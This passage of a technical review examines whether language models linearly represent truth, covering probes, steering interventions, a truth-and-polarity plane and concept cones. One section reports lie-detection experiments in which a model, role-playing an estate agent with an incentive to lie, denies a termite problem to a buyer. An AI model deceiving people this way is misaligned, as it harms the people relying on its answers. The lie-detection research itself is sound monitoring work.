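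However, the direction that separated true from false statements sometimes depended on the kind of statement. At layer 12, the direction for statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one for negated statements about cities. "Larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons separated in opposite directions, although in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction.

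The directions for cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association, which Beijing and China have whether or not the sentence contains "not", and that later layers compute truth and make it more prominent. On this account, the model builds up a general truth direction over its layers, and a researcher who looks too early will find a different feature.

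Training on statements together with their opposites should give a better truth direction by canceling features that track truth in one set and falsehood in the other. Suppose truth contributes a vector u to the difference in mean activations between true and false statements, and association contributes a vector v. The difference is then u + v for plain statements and u − v for negated ones. In a balanced mixture of the two, it is the average of these vectors, which is u.

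### Transfer to other topics

Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes on statements about cities, on those statements plus their negations, on "larger than" comparisons, or on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. They compared logistic regression, difference in means and contrast-consistent search, which can use each statement and its opposite as a pair. They then tested each probe on all of their datasets. Besides the simple sets, these included pairs of statements about cities joined by "and" or "or", 1,200 claims about companies, 4,450 miscellaneous claims and 31,960 statements adapted from CounterFact, a collection of facts about people, places and things.

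In both LLaMA-2-13B and the larger model, probes trained on the two kinds of number comparison correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish translations, whichever method was used to train the probes. This is probably the best evidence for a general direction from which truth can be read. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" has almost no words in common with "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'", and judging the two statements takes different kinds of knowledge. We would not expect a probe that had learned only about the sizes of numbers to work on Spanish vocabulary.

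Adding opposites to the training data improved average accuracy on the other datasets, as expected. For cities, most of the improvement came from negated translations, so the probe could have merely learned to handle "not". That can't explain why adding "smaller than" comparisons to "larger than" ones also improved transfer, since neither set contains "not" and both look very different from most of the test statements.

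In LLaMA-2-13B, all three methods transferred about equally well.

### Changing the answers

The methods differed much more when Marks and Tegmark used the resulting directions to change the model's answers about Spanish translations. The table gives the normalized indirect effects for LLaMA-2-13B, where 1 is a full effect.

| Training text | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
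| cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| cities | difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| cities and negated cities | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| cities and negated cities | difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| cities and negated cities | contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| larger than | logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| larger than | difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 |
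| larger than and smaller than | logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| larger than and smaller than | difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| larger than and smaller than | contrast-consistent search | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| likely and unlikely text | difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

When computed from statements about city locations and their negations, the difference-in-means vector closed 0.85 of the gap for false statements and 0.97 for true ones. So a vector computed only from sentences about cities can make the model answer "TRUE" for a wrong translation of a Spanish word almost as confidently as it does for a correct one. This is hard to explain if the vector represents only geography.

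Logistic regression on the same statements reached only 0.33 and 0.52, although its accuracy at classifying translations was very similar. Its shorter step may explain part of the difference.

Adding "smaller than" number comparisons made the probes more accurate on translations, but it reduced the effect of the difference in means from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements. Marks and Tegmark don't explain this discrepancy. One possible reason is that, in this model, true and false statements separate in nearly opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison. Averaging the two directions would then cancel most of the vector. The remaining vector could point in a good direction for reading truth but be too short to change many answers, since the experiment adds the difference in means without rescaling it.

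### Is it truth or likelihood?

Negated statements about cities give a reason to doubt that these directions represent how probable a text is. Truth and probability correlate at r = −0.63 for these statements, so a probe that tracked probability should tend to label the true ones false and the false ones true.

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely endings from unlikely ones in their control set of non-factual text. These probes were accurate on plain translations, where true statements are usually more probable, but did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Probes trained on cities and negated cities, by contrast, improved most on negated translations, where true statements are usually less probable. So LLaMA-2-13B linearly represents information about truth beyond how likely the text is.

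The intervention results are less reassuring. The difference in means between likely and unlikely endings closed 0.70 of the gap for false statements and 0.54 for true ones. The 0.70 is close to the 0.71 from "larger than" comparisons and well above the 0.26 from both kinds of comparison together. Marks and Tegmark call this a surprisingly good baseline and list its performance among the questions they couldn't answer.

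They suggest that the result may come from the close link between truth and probability in plain translations, the only statements used in the intervention experiments. A vector that made the model treat "silla" and "neighbor" as a likely pair could therefore produce the answer "TRUE" without representing truth. Repeating the interventions on negated statements could test this. If the vector represents likelihood, adding it to a negated statement should push the answer towards "FALSE", while a truth vector should still push it towards "TRUE". It would also help to include a random vector of the same length, which the published comparison lacks.

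The direction from cities and negated cities had larger effects than the one from likely text, and the difference was greatest for true statements (0.97 compared with 0.54). This suggests that the first direction represents something besides likelihood, but an intervention score of 0.7 on plain translations is not good evidence that a vector represents truth.

### Training on many datasets

Another way to look for a general direction is to train a probe on so many kinds of text that features specific to one kind stop being useful. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers for *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They trained probes on 41 and tested them on the other eight, which involved different tasks: completing sentences, answering questions from memory and summarizing text. A hyperplane is the flat boundary at right angles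 to a probe's direction, so a "universal hyperplane" means one direction that works everywhere.

A logistic regression probe trained on TruthfulQA alone, using LLaMA2-7B-chat, was right 82 per cent of the time on TruthfulQA but only 54 per cent on the eight test datasets, where chance is 50. Training on the 41 datasets raised accuracy on the test datasets to 69 per cent, and the difference in means reached 70. Asking the model directly whether an answer was correct gave 65 per cent. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The same method reached 77 per cent with Mistral-7B, a newer model.

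These results helped to show that poor transfer from one dataset doesn't rule out a shared direction. If every dataset has its own misleading features, a probe trained on a single dataset will pick them up whether or not a shared direction exists. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) have since reached a similar conclusion for several kinds of truth.

But Liu and colleagues used the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up a model's attention steps, so they didn't find a direction in the residual stream. They trained a separate probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads, selected the heads that did best on each dataset, and joined those heads' outputs into one long vector. The final probe could therefore combine information from many layers, and it beat probes on the residual stream by at least three percentage points. Liu and colleagues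 also ran no interventions. GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for several of the datasets, including some of the test sets, so the probe may have learned partly to recognize machine-written text.

More recently, Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured how much a single direction captures at one layer. He used pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." In each pair, he subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's, then took the direction along which these differences were largest. Both sentences end with a full stop, so their last token is the same and the direction can't simply represent the words "star" and "planet".

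For 45 pairs of common facts that the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gets right, this direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.989 for a logistic regression probe. When Vicidomini shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, including choosing the best layer, the AUROC averaged only 0.588. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.638 for his direction and 0.841 for logistic regression.

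The gap alone doesn't establish Vicidomini's interpretation, that truth takes up more dimensions when the facts are unfamiliar or varied. The logistic regression probe that scored 0.841 also projects each activation onto a single vector, though a different one from the direction along which the pairs differed most. A trained probe can do better because it cancels unrelated variation, even if truth has only one dimension.

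### Why a model might learn to track truth

Language models may learn a truth direction because it helps them predict text, even though much of that text is false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict what comes next.

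They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event was factual. About 2.1 per cent of the events were marked as certainly not factual. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have this label 0.044 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 per cent, about twice as high. This is only indirect support, because the label marks events that the text presents as not having happened. An article that correctly reports that nobody resigned would contain such an event.

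To study the idea in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues invented a tiny language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example is "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random.

Consider a model that has memorized all the facts and has to predict the last token. If it ignores the first half of the text, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ. If it checks the first attribute, it knows whether to expect a correct attribute or a random one. When there are very many attributes, checking reduces the average prediction loss by

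H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, which is exactly the uncertainty about whether the text is true. The saving is one bit if half of the texts are true and only 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are. So there is always some benefit to tracking truth, as long as the data contain both kinds of text.

### How one layer can compute it

A transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP can learn to do this. Write in(France) for the direction that represents "France's capital" as an input, and out(Paris) for the direction that makes "Paris" a more likely prediction. Setting all the learned strengths to 1, the attention layer reads the following from each token:

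- "France's capital" contributes −in(France) + out(Paris).
- "Paris" contributes in(France) − out(Paris).
- "Rome" contributes in(Italy) − out(Rome).

The attention layer averages the contributions of the subject and the attribute. For "France's capital" and "Paris", the contributions cancel, so the average is zero. For "France's capital" and "Rome", nothing cancels, so the average contains four perpendicular components, each of length ½.

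The model adds this average to two vectors already in the attribute's residual stream, one for the word and one for its position in the text, each of length one. The total is shorter if the statement is true (√2, or about 1.41) than if it is false (√3, or about 1.73).

A linear probe can't use this difference before the next step, because each vector is still the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The vectors for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" therefore add up to the same vector as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". Any linear score gives the two true statements the same total as the two false ones, so it can't put both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it.

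The model then normalizes each vector, rescaling it to a standard length as transformers do. Dividing by the length changes the position component, which was 1 for every statement, to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true statements and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones. A probe using only this component can now separate true from false perfectly. In this model, a linear truth direction exists because normalization converts a difference in length into a difference along a fixed direction.

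The same cancellation improves the model's predictions. When the model reaches "Churchill's nationality" after a true statement, "British" stands out. After a false statement, the leftover out(Paris) is as strong as out(British), so the model is less confident in the fact it has memorized. Lower confidence is correct here because the next attribute will be random.

### Two phases of training

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer model with 512 subjects and 512 attributes, letting it learn its own embeddings and attention. With 99 per cent of the texts true, it memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches. It then predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even after a false statement. A linear probe abruptly began to separate true from false texts only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false statements. As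 the theory predicts, the probe worked only on activations taken after normalization.

The order makes sense, because a model can't classify "France's capital, Rome" as false until it has learned that the capital is Paris. The direction still appeared when 99.9 per cent of the texts were true, but not when all of them were. Small transformers with MLP steps, trained on pairs of CounterFact sentences that were both true or both false, went through the same two phases. Each of these models learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work. The experiments show how a truth direction could arise for one topic, but not whether the directions for different topics would coincide. The incentive favours a shared direction, though, because a writer who is wrong about one topic may well be wrong about the next.

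Some of the predictions hold in ordinary pretrained models. When two false sentences came before a statement about which language someone speaks, LLaMA3-8B gave the correct language a probability about 4.6 times lower than after two true sentences. Adding three times the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer again. This fits the idea that the model's representation of truth determines how much it relies on what it has memorized.

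Ravfogel and colleagues also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. They measured what share of facts the model could complete, and how well a linear probe could classify the preceding sentences as true or false. After 1,000 steps, the model could complete almost no facts and the probe's AUROC was 0.47. After 20,000 steps, it could complete 66 per cent and the AUROC was 0.75. By the end of training, these had reached 88 per cent and 0.83. Both measures rose together for much of training, so the phases were far less distinct than in the small model.

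The mechanism also seems to be different in Pythia-6.9B, where there was no evidence that normalization creates the separation. Instead, the separation builds up gradually over many layers. The small model therefore shows that predicting text can be enough to produce a truth direction, but it doesn't explain how large models compute theirs.

### Truth or common belief

This research supports the claim that a capable model has a direction that distinguishes true from false simple statements across quite different topics, and that adding a vector along it changes the model's answers. It doesn't show that this is the only direction that would do so. Several vectors changed answers in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, including one computed from text with no facts in it, and the size of an effect doesn't show whether two vectors point the same way. Researchers also disagree about how far the direction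 extends beyond simple statements, and Poulis and colleagues argue that it is less universal than earlier studies suggested.

It is also unclear whether the direction represents truth or common belief. Marks and Tegmark's plain statements can't distinguish the two, and neither can negated statements, since anyone who knows that Paris is in France also knows that "The city of Paris is not in France" is false. Negated statements do separate truth from how probable a sentence is, but not from how likely people are to agree with it.

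Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation makes this problem more serious. In their invented language, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often. If most texts gave Rome as the capital of France, the same training would produce a direction that classified "Rome" as true, and tracking it would reduce the prediction loss just as well. To tell truth from common belief, researchers would need false statements that most texts repeat but that a model could still identify as false from other things it has learned. The invented language has no such statements because its facts are unrelated, so the model can't check one against another.

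## The case for a plane: truth and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes classified most statements about science correctly but got most of the negated versions wrong. Bürger and colleagues trace this failure to a second direction in the model's activations. One direction points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, while the other reverses for negated ones. Training a probe only on affirmative statements can't separate the two directions, because both classify all of the training data correctly.

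Their statements covered six topics, each in affirmative and negated form. They gave the model each statement without any instructions and recorded its activations at the final full stop.

### The fitted model

Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The model of Bürger and colleagues is then

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

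Here μ is the mean activation of the statement's dataset. Affirmative and negated statements about the same topic count as separate datasets, so μ includes whatever depends only on the topic or on the presence of "not". The general truth direction, t_G, is added with the sign of τ, and the polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, with the sign of τ·p.

| Statement | τ | p | τ·p | Position relative to μ |
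|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |

In these examples, τ·p is +1 whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, with or without "not". So t_P could represent whether the city and the country belong together, rather than whether the sentence is true. A model presumably has to work out whether they belong together before it can take the "not" into account. Marks and Tegmark similarly suggested that early layers represent close association.

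To find the two vectors, Bürger and colleagues minimize the total squared distance between the real activations and the ones the formula predicts. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution is simple when the data contain equal numbers of each kind of statement. Let δ_A be the difference in means for affirmative statements, averaged over topics, and δ_N the same for negated ones. The formula implies that

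δ_A = 2(t_G + t_P) and δ_N = 2(t_G − t_P),

and therefore

t_G = (δ_A + δ_N)/4 and t_P = (δ_A − δ_N)/4.

So t_G has the same direction as the difference in means from a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements, like the one Marks and Tegmark used for cities.

### Why a probe trained without "not" fails

A probe trained on affirmative statements finds roughly the direction t_G + t_P. Suppose it scores a true negated statement, which lies at t_G − t_P relative to its dataset's mean. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the score is

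(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

A false negated statement gets the same score as a true one, but with the opposite sign. If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones, though it separates them less clearly than it does affirmative statements. If the two vectors are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, it ranks the false ones above the true ones.

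Vicidomini found a strong reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. He wrote each fact in four forms (affirmative and negated, true and false) and tested the directions on facts he had not used to compute them. At layer 14, the direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. On the same negated statements, t_G had an AUROC of 0.954.

He also measured a cosine of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated truth directions, which puts them about 115 degrees apart. From this we can estimate the relative lengths of t_G and t_P. If the two are perpendicular, then

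cosine = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²).

Setting this to −0.415 gives |t_P|²/|t_G|² = 1.415/0.585 ≈ 2.42, so t_P is about 1.56 times as long as t_G. The assumption that they are perpendicular is easy to interpret. Since

(δ_A + δ_N) · (δ_A − δ_N) = |δ_A|² − |δ_N|²,

it holds exactly when true and false statements are as far apart in negated sentences as in affirmative ones. If those distances differ, 1.56 is only an approximation.

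Another of Vicidomini's results suggests that t_P is the longer vector. He took pairs of statements that differed in truth, mixed affirmative pairs with negated ones, and looked for the direction along which the differences within pairs were largest, without using information about which pairs were negated. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G.

The fitted model predicts this. The differences within pairs are 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. In an equal mixture, their average squared size is 4|t_G|² along t_G and 4|t_P|² along t_P, so the strongest direction follows the longer vector, t_P. In this model, a researcher who collected pairs of both polarities and took the strongest direction would find it nearly useless for separating true from false across the whole collection.

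### Testing the directions on a new topic

Negated and affirmative statements about the same cities share a lot besides truth, so Bürger and colleagues tested the directions on new topics. They computed t_G and t_P from five topics, using both polarities, and classified statements about the sixth. They repeated this so that each topic was held out once.

In LLaMA3-8B, t_G was highly accurate on both affirmative and negated statements. t_P was accurate on affirmative statements but got almost every negated one wrong. An uninformative direction would get about half of them right, so accuracy near zero means that t_P carries over to new topics as reliably as t_G does, but with its sign reversed on negated statements, as the formula predicts.

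In this test, the cut-off between true and false was the mean of the new dataset. That works because about half of the dataset's statements are true, but someone checking a single new sentence wouldn't have that information. So the experiment shows that the directions transfer to new topics, but not that a fixed cut-off does.

In the final version of their paper, Bürger and colleagues report the two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They call it universal in the sense that it appears in all four models.

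An affirmative truth direction and a negated one would describe the same plane, since each pair of vectors can be computed from the other. Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P because of how number comparisons behave. In LLaMA3-8B, true and false statements such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separate along t_G but not along t_P, as if they were neither affirmative nor negated. With an affirmative and a negated direction, a researcher would have to assign each comparison to a category that doesn't fit. This result may not hold for every model, because Marks and Tegmark found that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B.

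### How many dimensions does truth occupy?

Two directions are enough for affirmative and negated statements, but other kinds of sentence might need more. To find out, Bürger and colleagues isolated the variation related to truth and counted its main directions:

1. Subtract each dataset's mean from its activations, which removes differences between topics and sentence forms.
2. Average the true statements and the false statements in each dataset separately, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth.
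3. Apply principal component analysis to these averages, starting with affirmative statements and adding other kinds.

In the first version of the paper, from July 2024, one component accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance for affirmative statements. After the first step, the true and false averages in a balanced dataset are mirror images, so six topics can provide at most six independent directions. If the variance were spread evenly over six directions, each would account for only 17 per cent. When negated statements are included, two components account for more than 60 per cent, and they roughly match t_G and t_P. Adding statements joined with "and" or "or" doesn't produce a sizeable third component.

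That still leaves up to 40 per cent of the truth-related variance outside the plane. To examine this remainder, Bürger and colleagues removed the components along t_G and t_P from the training activations and trained new directions on the rest. A new direction could still separate true from false statements about cities, which suggests that each topic has features of its own that happen to correlate with truth. After the removal, however, a direction trained on affirmative and negated statements no longer worked on other statements.

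In one case, though, a new direction outside the plane did separate true from false statements containing "and" or "or". This happened when Bürger and colleagues included statements with "and" in the training data. The plane therefore doesn't contain everything that generalizes. They consider the extra structure minor, because it accounts for little of the variance and t_G already separates these statements well. They also accept that kinds of statement they didn't test could reveal more structure outside the plane.

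The number of dimensions therefore depends on which sentences are analyzed. With affirmative statements alone, the same analysis finds one dimension. A second appears only when the data include sentences in which another property, here negation, changes how truth is represented.

### Joined statements and lies

The joined statements also test whether t_G is more than a correction for "not". One example is the statement that Al Ain City is in the United Arab Emirates and Jilin is in China, which the model has to combine two facts to judge. Bürger and colleagues made each half true with probability 1/√2, about 71 per cent, so that about half of the "and" statements were true.

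A direction learned from affirmative and negated statements separated true joined statements from false ones better than a direction learned from affirmative statements alone. Adding joined statements to the training data brought only a small further improvement. Training on negated statements therefore also helped with sentences that don't contain "not", which is good evidence that training on both kinds makes the direction more general.

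Bürger and colleagues classify statements with a method called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It projects each statement's activations onto t_G and onto a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, then combines the two scores with logistic regression. Unlike t_P, the second direction doesn't separate true statements from false ones. Its score only shifts the cut-off between true and false, which needs to be slightly different for affirmative and negated statements.

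In the final version, Bürger and colleagues report an accuracy of 94 per cent both for factual statements and for lies that the model itself generates. The first version reports a lower average, about 75 per cent, for joined statements, possibly because the cut-off was wrong for sentences of this form even where t_G ranked them well.

The test on lies used 52 role-playing scenarios, half of which gave the model a reason to lie. In one, the model played an estate agent who needed to sell a house with a hidden termite problem. When a buyer asked about insects, the model replied that it didn't know of any. The classifier had learned only from sentences on topics such as cities and chemical symbols, but here it had to detect a reply that was false because of information in the prompt. Its accuracy was 93.8 per cent, plus or minus 1.5, according to the slides from Bürger and colleagues' conference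 presentation.

The classifier may have detected the incentive to lie rather than the lies themselves. The model mostly lied when it had an incentive and was mostly honest otherwise, so a classifier that detected the incentive would also have scored well. In the first version of the paper, Bürger and colleagues examine honest replies given despite an incentive to lie, but there were only six. The reported accuracy has also changed between versions. An older abstract, still on the conference website, gives 82 per cent for lies, so the result may be sensitive to details of the method or the test.

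In the first version, TTPD did about as well as ordinary logistic regression on new topics and better on joined statements and lies. One likely reason is that t_G is a difference in means, whereas logistic regression can use any feature that improves its fit to the training statements, including features that are misleading in other settings.

### Does a second direction refute the first?

The plane is consistent with the claim that truth can be read from one direction. In the experiments above, t_G alone separates true from false statements of both polarities, and a probe trained on both can find it. Even TTPD amounts to one direction if it is a purely linear classifier, because a weighted sum of two projections is a projection onto a single vector. To that extent, Levinstein and Herrmann's result reflects a gap in their probes' training data, which had no examples from the original topics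 that could distinguish t_G from t_G + t_P.

But the training data can't fully explain the failure. If activations varied with truth only along t_G, a probe trained on affirmative statements would have worked on negated ones too. The failure requires both a second direction along which activations vary with truth and a training set with only affirmative statements.

The plane counts against the claim that truth can be read along only one direction, at least for affirmative statements, where t_P also works on new topics. On a mixture of affirmative and negated statements, t_P fails, and no other direction in these experiments works as well as t_G.

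Using t_G alone also leaves true and false statements closer together than using both vectors, which matters when activations scatter widely. If we know a statement's polarity, we can score it along t_G + t_P when it is affirmative and along t_G − t_P when it is negated. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the average true and false statements are then 2√(|t_G|² + |t_P|²) apart, compared with 2|t_G| along t_G. If t_P is 1.56 times as long as t_G, as estimated for Qwen2.5-1.5B, t_G preserves only 54 per cent of the separation.

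A linear probe can't recover the rest of the information about truth, because it would have to multiply the t_P score by the polarity. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier uses only one of the two truth dimensions and that using both would require a reliable estimate of polarity. They expect that using both would make classification much more accurate in Gemma-7B. So the plane contains more usable information about truth than any single direction in it, even though one direction is enough to classify most simple statements.

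All of this concerns reading. To produce the model's answers, later layers could use t_G, t_P or something else that correlates with them.

### Could t_G be a mixture too?

The affirmative truth direction looked like a single feature until researchers tested it on negated statements. In July 2024, a reader of an online summary by Bürger and colleagues asked whether t_G might also turn out to combine several features, one of which might, for example, track truth in English and reverse in French.

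The algebra would be the same as for negation. Suppose truth contributes u in every language, while another vector v contributes with one sign in English and the opposite sign in French. A classifier trained on English statements would learn t_G = u + v, and we couldn't tell from the English data that this direction had two parts. In French, true and false statements would separate along u − v. If u and v were perpendicular and v were longer, the classifier would score false French statements above true ones, as probes trained on affirmative statements do with negated ones.

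Bürger agreed that they couldn't rule this out, since nobody can test every change in the input. He pointed out that t_G had worked fairly well on new topics, new kinds of statement, sentences ending in other tokens (such as an exclamation mark), and the role-playing scenarios, which he considered an especially large change. But he thought high confidence would take many more tests, and he doubted whether elementary features exist at all.

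His answer is reasonable, but the tests can't show that t_G has only one component, because no classification test would separate two components that always changed together. The tests can show that t_G still works when a particular property changes, and each success makes it less likely that t_G contains a large component that reverses with that property. This limit wouldn't matter to a researcher who only wants to classify statements.

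### A plane at one layer

Bürger and colleagues studied LLaMA3-8B only at layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues argue that the plane depends on the choice of layer. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a closely related model, in experiments that also covered harder tasks and different instructions.

Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they nearly always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes began to work on negated statements too, even though they were trained only on affirmative ones.

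Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along each direction.

| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| later middle layers | shrinking | larger than t_P's |

They conclude that the plane reflects a stage of transition in the model's processing and isn't a universal property of truth directions.

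If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the two vectors, so the cosine formula applies again. At layer 7, the ratio is about 3.8, so t_P is nearly twice as long as t_G, and the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is about −0.58. The cosine is about zero at layer 12, where the affirmative and negated directions are roughly perpendicular, and becomes positive after that. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B.

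Bürger and colleagues may have chosen their layer in a way that favoured a plane. They measured how far apart true and false statements were within each dataset, and in the fitted model t_P contributes to that distance as much as t_G does. The measure is therefore likely to peak where both directions are strong. Looking for the layer where one direction best classifies both polarities might have led them to a later layer.

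Poulis and colleagues also say that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but their results fit better with probes that capture whether the city and country belong together. A probe that detected only "not" would give all negated statements similar scores, so its AUROC on them would be near 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires a direction that tracks truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. A probe that captured whether the city and country belong together would follow this pattern.

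The timing differs between models. Vicidomini found that t_P was still dominant in Qwen2.5-1.5B at layers 14 and 15 of 28. Poulis and colleagues tested only Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and they don't know whether larger models follow the same pattern.

The evidence for a transition is also only correlational. As t_G grows, t_P shrinks, as we would expect if the model first matched the city with the country and then applied the "not". But the model could also compute t_G separately, while t_P fades because later layers no longer use it. To help distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could replace the component along t_P with its mean at layer 7 and check whether t_G still separates negated statements at layer 20. If it didn't, that would suggest that the model computes t_G from t_P.

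## The case for a multi-dimensional cone

The plane describes where true and false statements lie in a model's activations. Yu and colleagues looked instead for perpendicular directions that change a model's answer when an experimenter intervenes along them. In each of two models they tested, they found five such directions, and random mixtures of the five changed nearly every answer. They call the set of all such mixtures a concept cone.

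### Why a cone and not a subspace

Take k vectors v₁, …, vₖ of length one, each at right angles to all the others. Mathematicians call such vectors orthonormal. The cone they generate contains every sum

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ, with all λᵢ ≥ 0,

except the zero vector, which has no direction. One vector gives a ray, which is just a single direction. Two vectors give a quarter of a plane, and three give a region shaped like the corner of a room. The original vectors, or basis vectors, are the cone's edges.

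The subspace spanned by the same vectors also includes sums with negative coefficients, so it contains the opposite of every vector in it. This makes it unsuitable for steering, because if adding v to the activations for a false statement turns "No" into "Yes", adding −v should make "No" more likely. The cone excludes these opposites by requiring non-negative coefficients. Five coefficients can have 32 combinations of signs, and only one of them belongs to the cone, so a five-dimensional cone fills only 1/32 of its subspace.

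For ablation, the reason is less obvious, because removing the component along v is the same operation as removing the component along −v. The relative signs of the coefficients matter here. Suppose the activation for a true statement has a component of 3 along each of v₁ and v₂, and later layers add the two components and answer "Yes" if the total is above 4.

| Ablated direction | In the cone? | Components left | Total | Answer |
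|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3 and 3 | 6 | Yes |
| v₁ | yes | 0 and 3 | 3 | No |
| v₂ | yes | 3 and 0 | 3 | No |
| (v₁ + v₂)/√2 | yes | 0 and 0 | 0 | No |
| (v₁ − v₂)/√2 | no | 3 and 3 | 6 | Yes |

Ablating any direction between v₁ and v₂ leaves a total of 3 or less, so every direction in the cone works. The last direction lies in the same plane but outside the cone. The activation has no component along it, so ablating it changes nothing. Later layers in this example use only one total, so a cone of working directions doesn't by itself show that truth has several dimensions.

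In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues developed the cone-finding method to study how models represent refusal. Yu and colleagues modified its training objective and applied it to truth.

### Other meanings of "cone" and "multi-dimensional"

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) uses the term "concept cone" differently. Its cone contains all non-negative combinations of a dictionary of concept directions, which needn't be perpendicular and usually stand for different concepts. Moving within that cone changes which concepts are present, whereas every direction in the cone for truth should have the same effect.

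Researchers studying concepts with many values, such as animals or countries, also look for more than one dimension. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared several shapes by sampling points from each and moving a model's activations towards them. Affine subspaces, which are flat like ordinary subspaces but needn't pass through zero, steered more reliably than single directions. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (2026) explains that sampling from such a subspace produces varied outputs that all belong to the concept. For animals, one point might make a model write about horses and another about frogs.

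Each sample from a truth cone is supposed to produce the same switch from one answer to the other, so the extra dimensions don't have this purpose. Appapogu and colleagues note that a single direction is often enough to steer a concept with only two values. So there was no obvious need for a truth cone, and it took an experiment to find out whether models have one.

### The statements and the prompts

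Yu and colleagues used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion. Each prompt has an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" according to whether a statement is accurate, followed by the statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." The wording of the instruction can influence the answer, and the paper lists four versions.

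The statements come from Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset and from two datasets, about chemical symbols and animal classes, in the collection that Azaria and Mitchell built for their probes. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by replacing part of a true one with a random wrong value, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025). For example, "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" became "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34".

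Servedio and colleagues criticize this collection because many of its false statements are too obviously false, such as one about zebras flying. This partly helps the cone experiments, because Yu and colleagues use the models' own answers as labels, and the models were nearly always right about these statements. But the results may not extend to the subtler errors that a language model is more likely to make.

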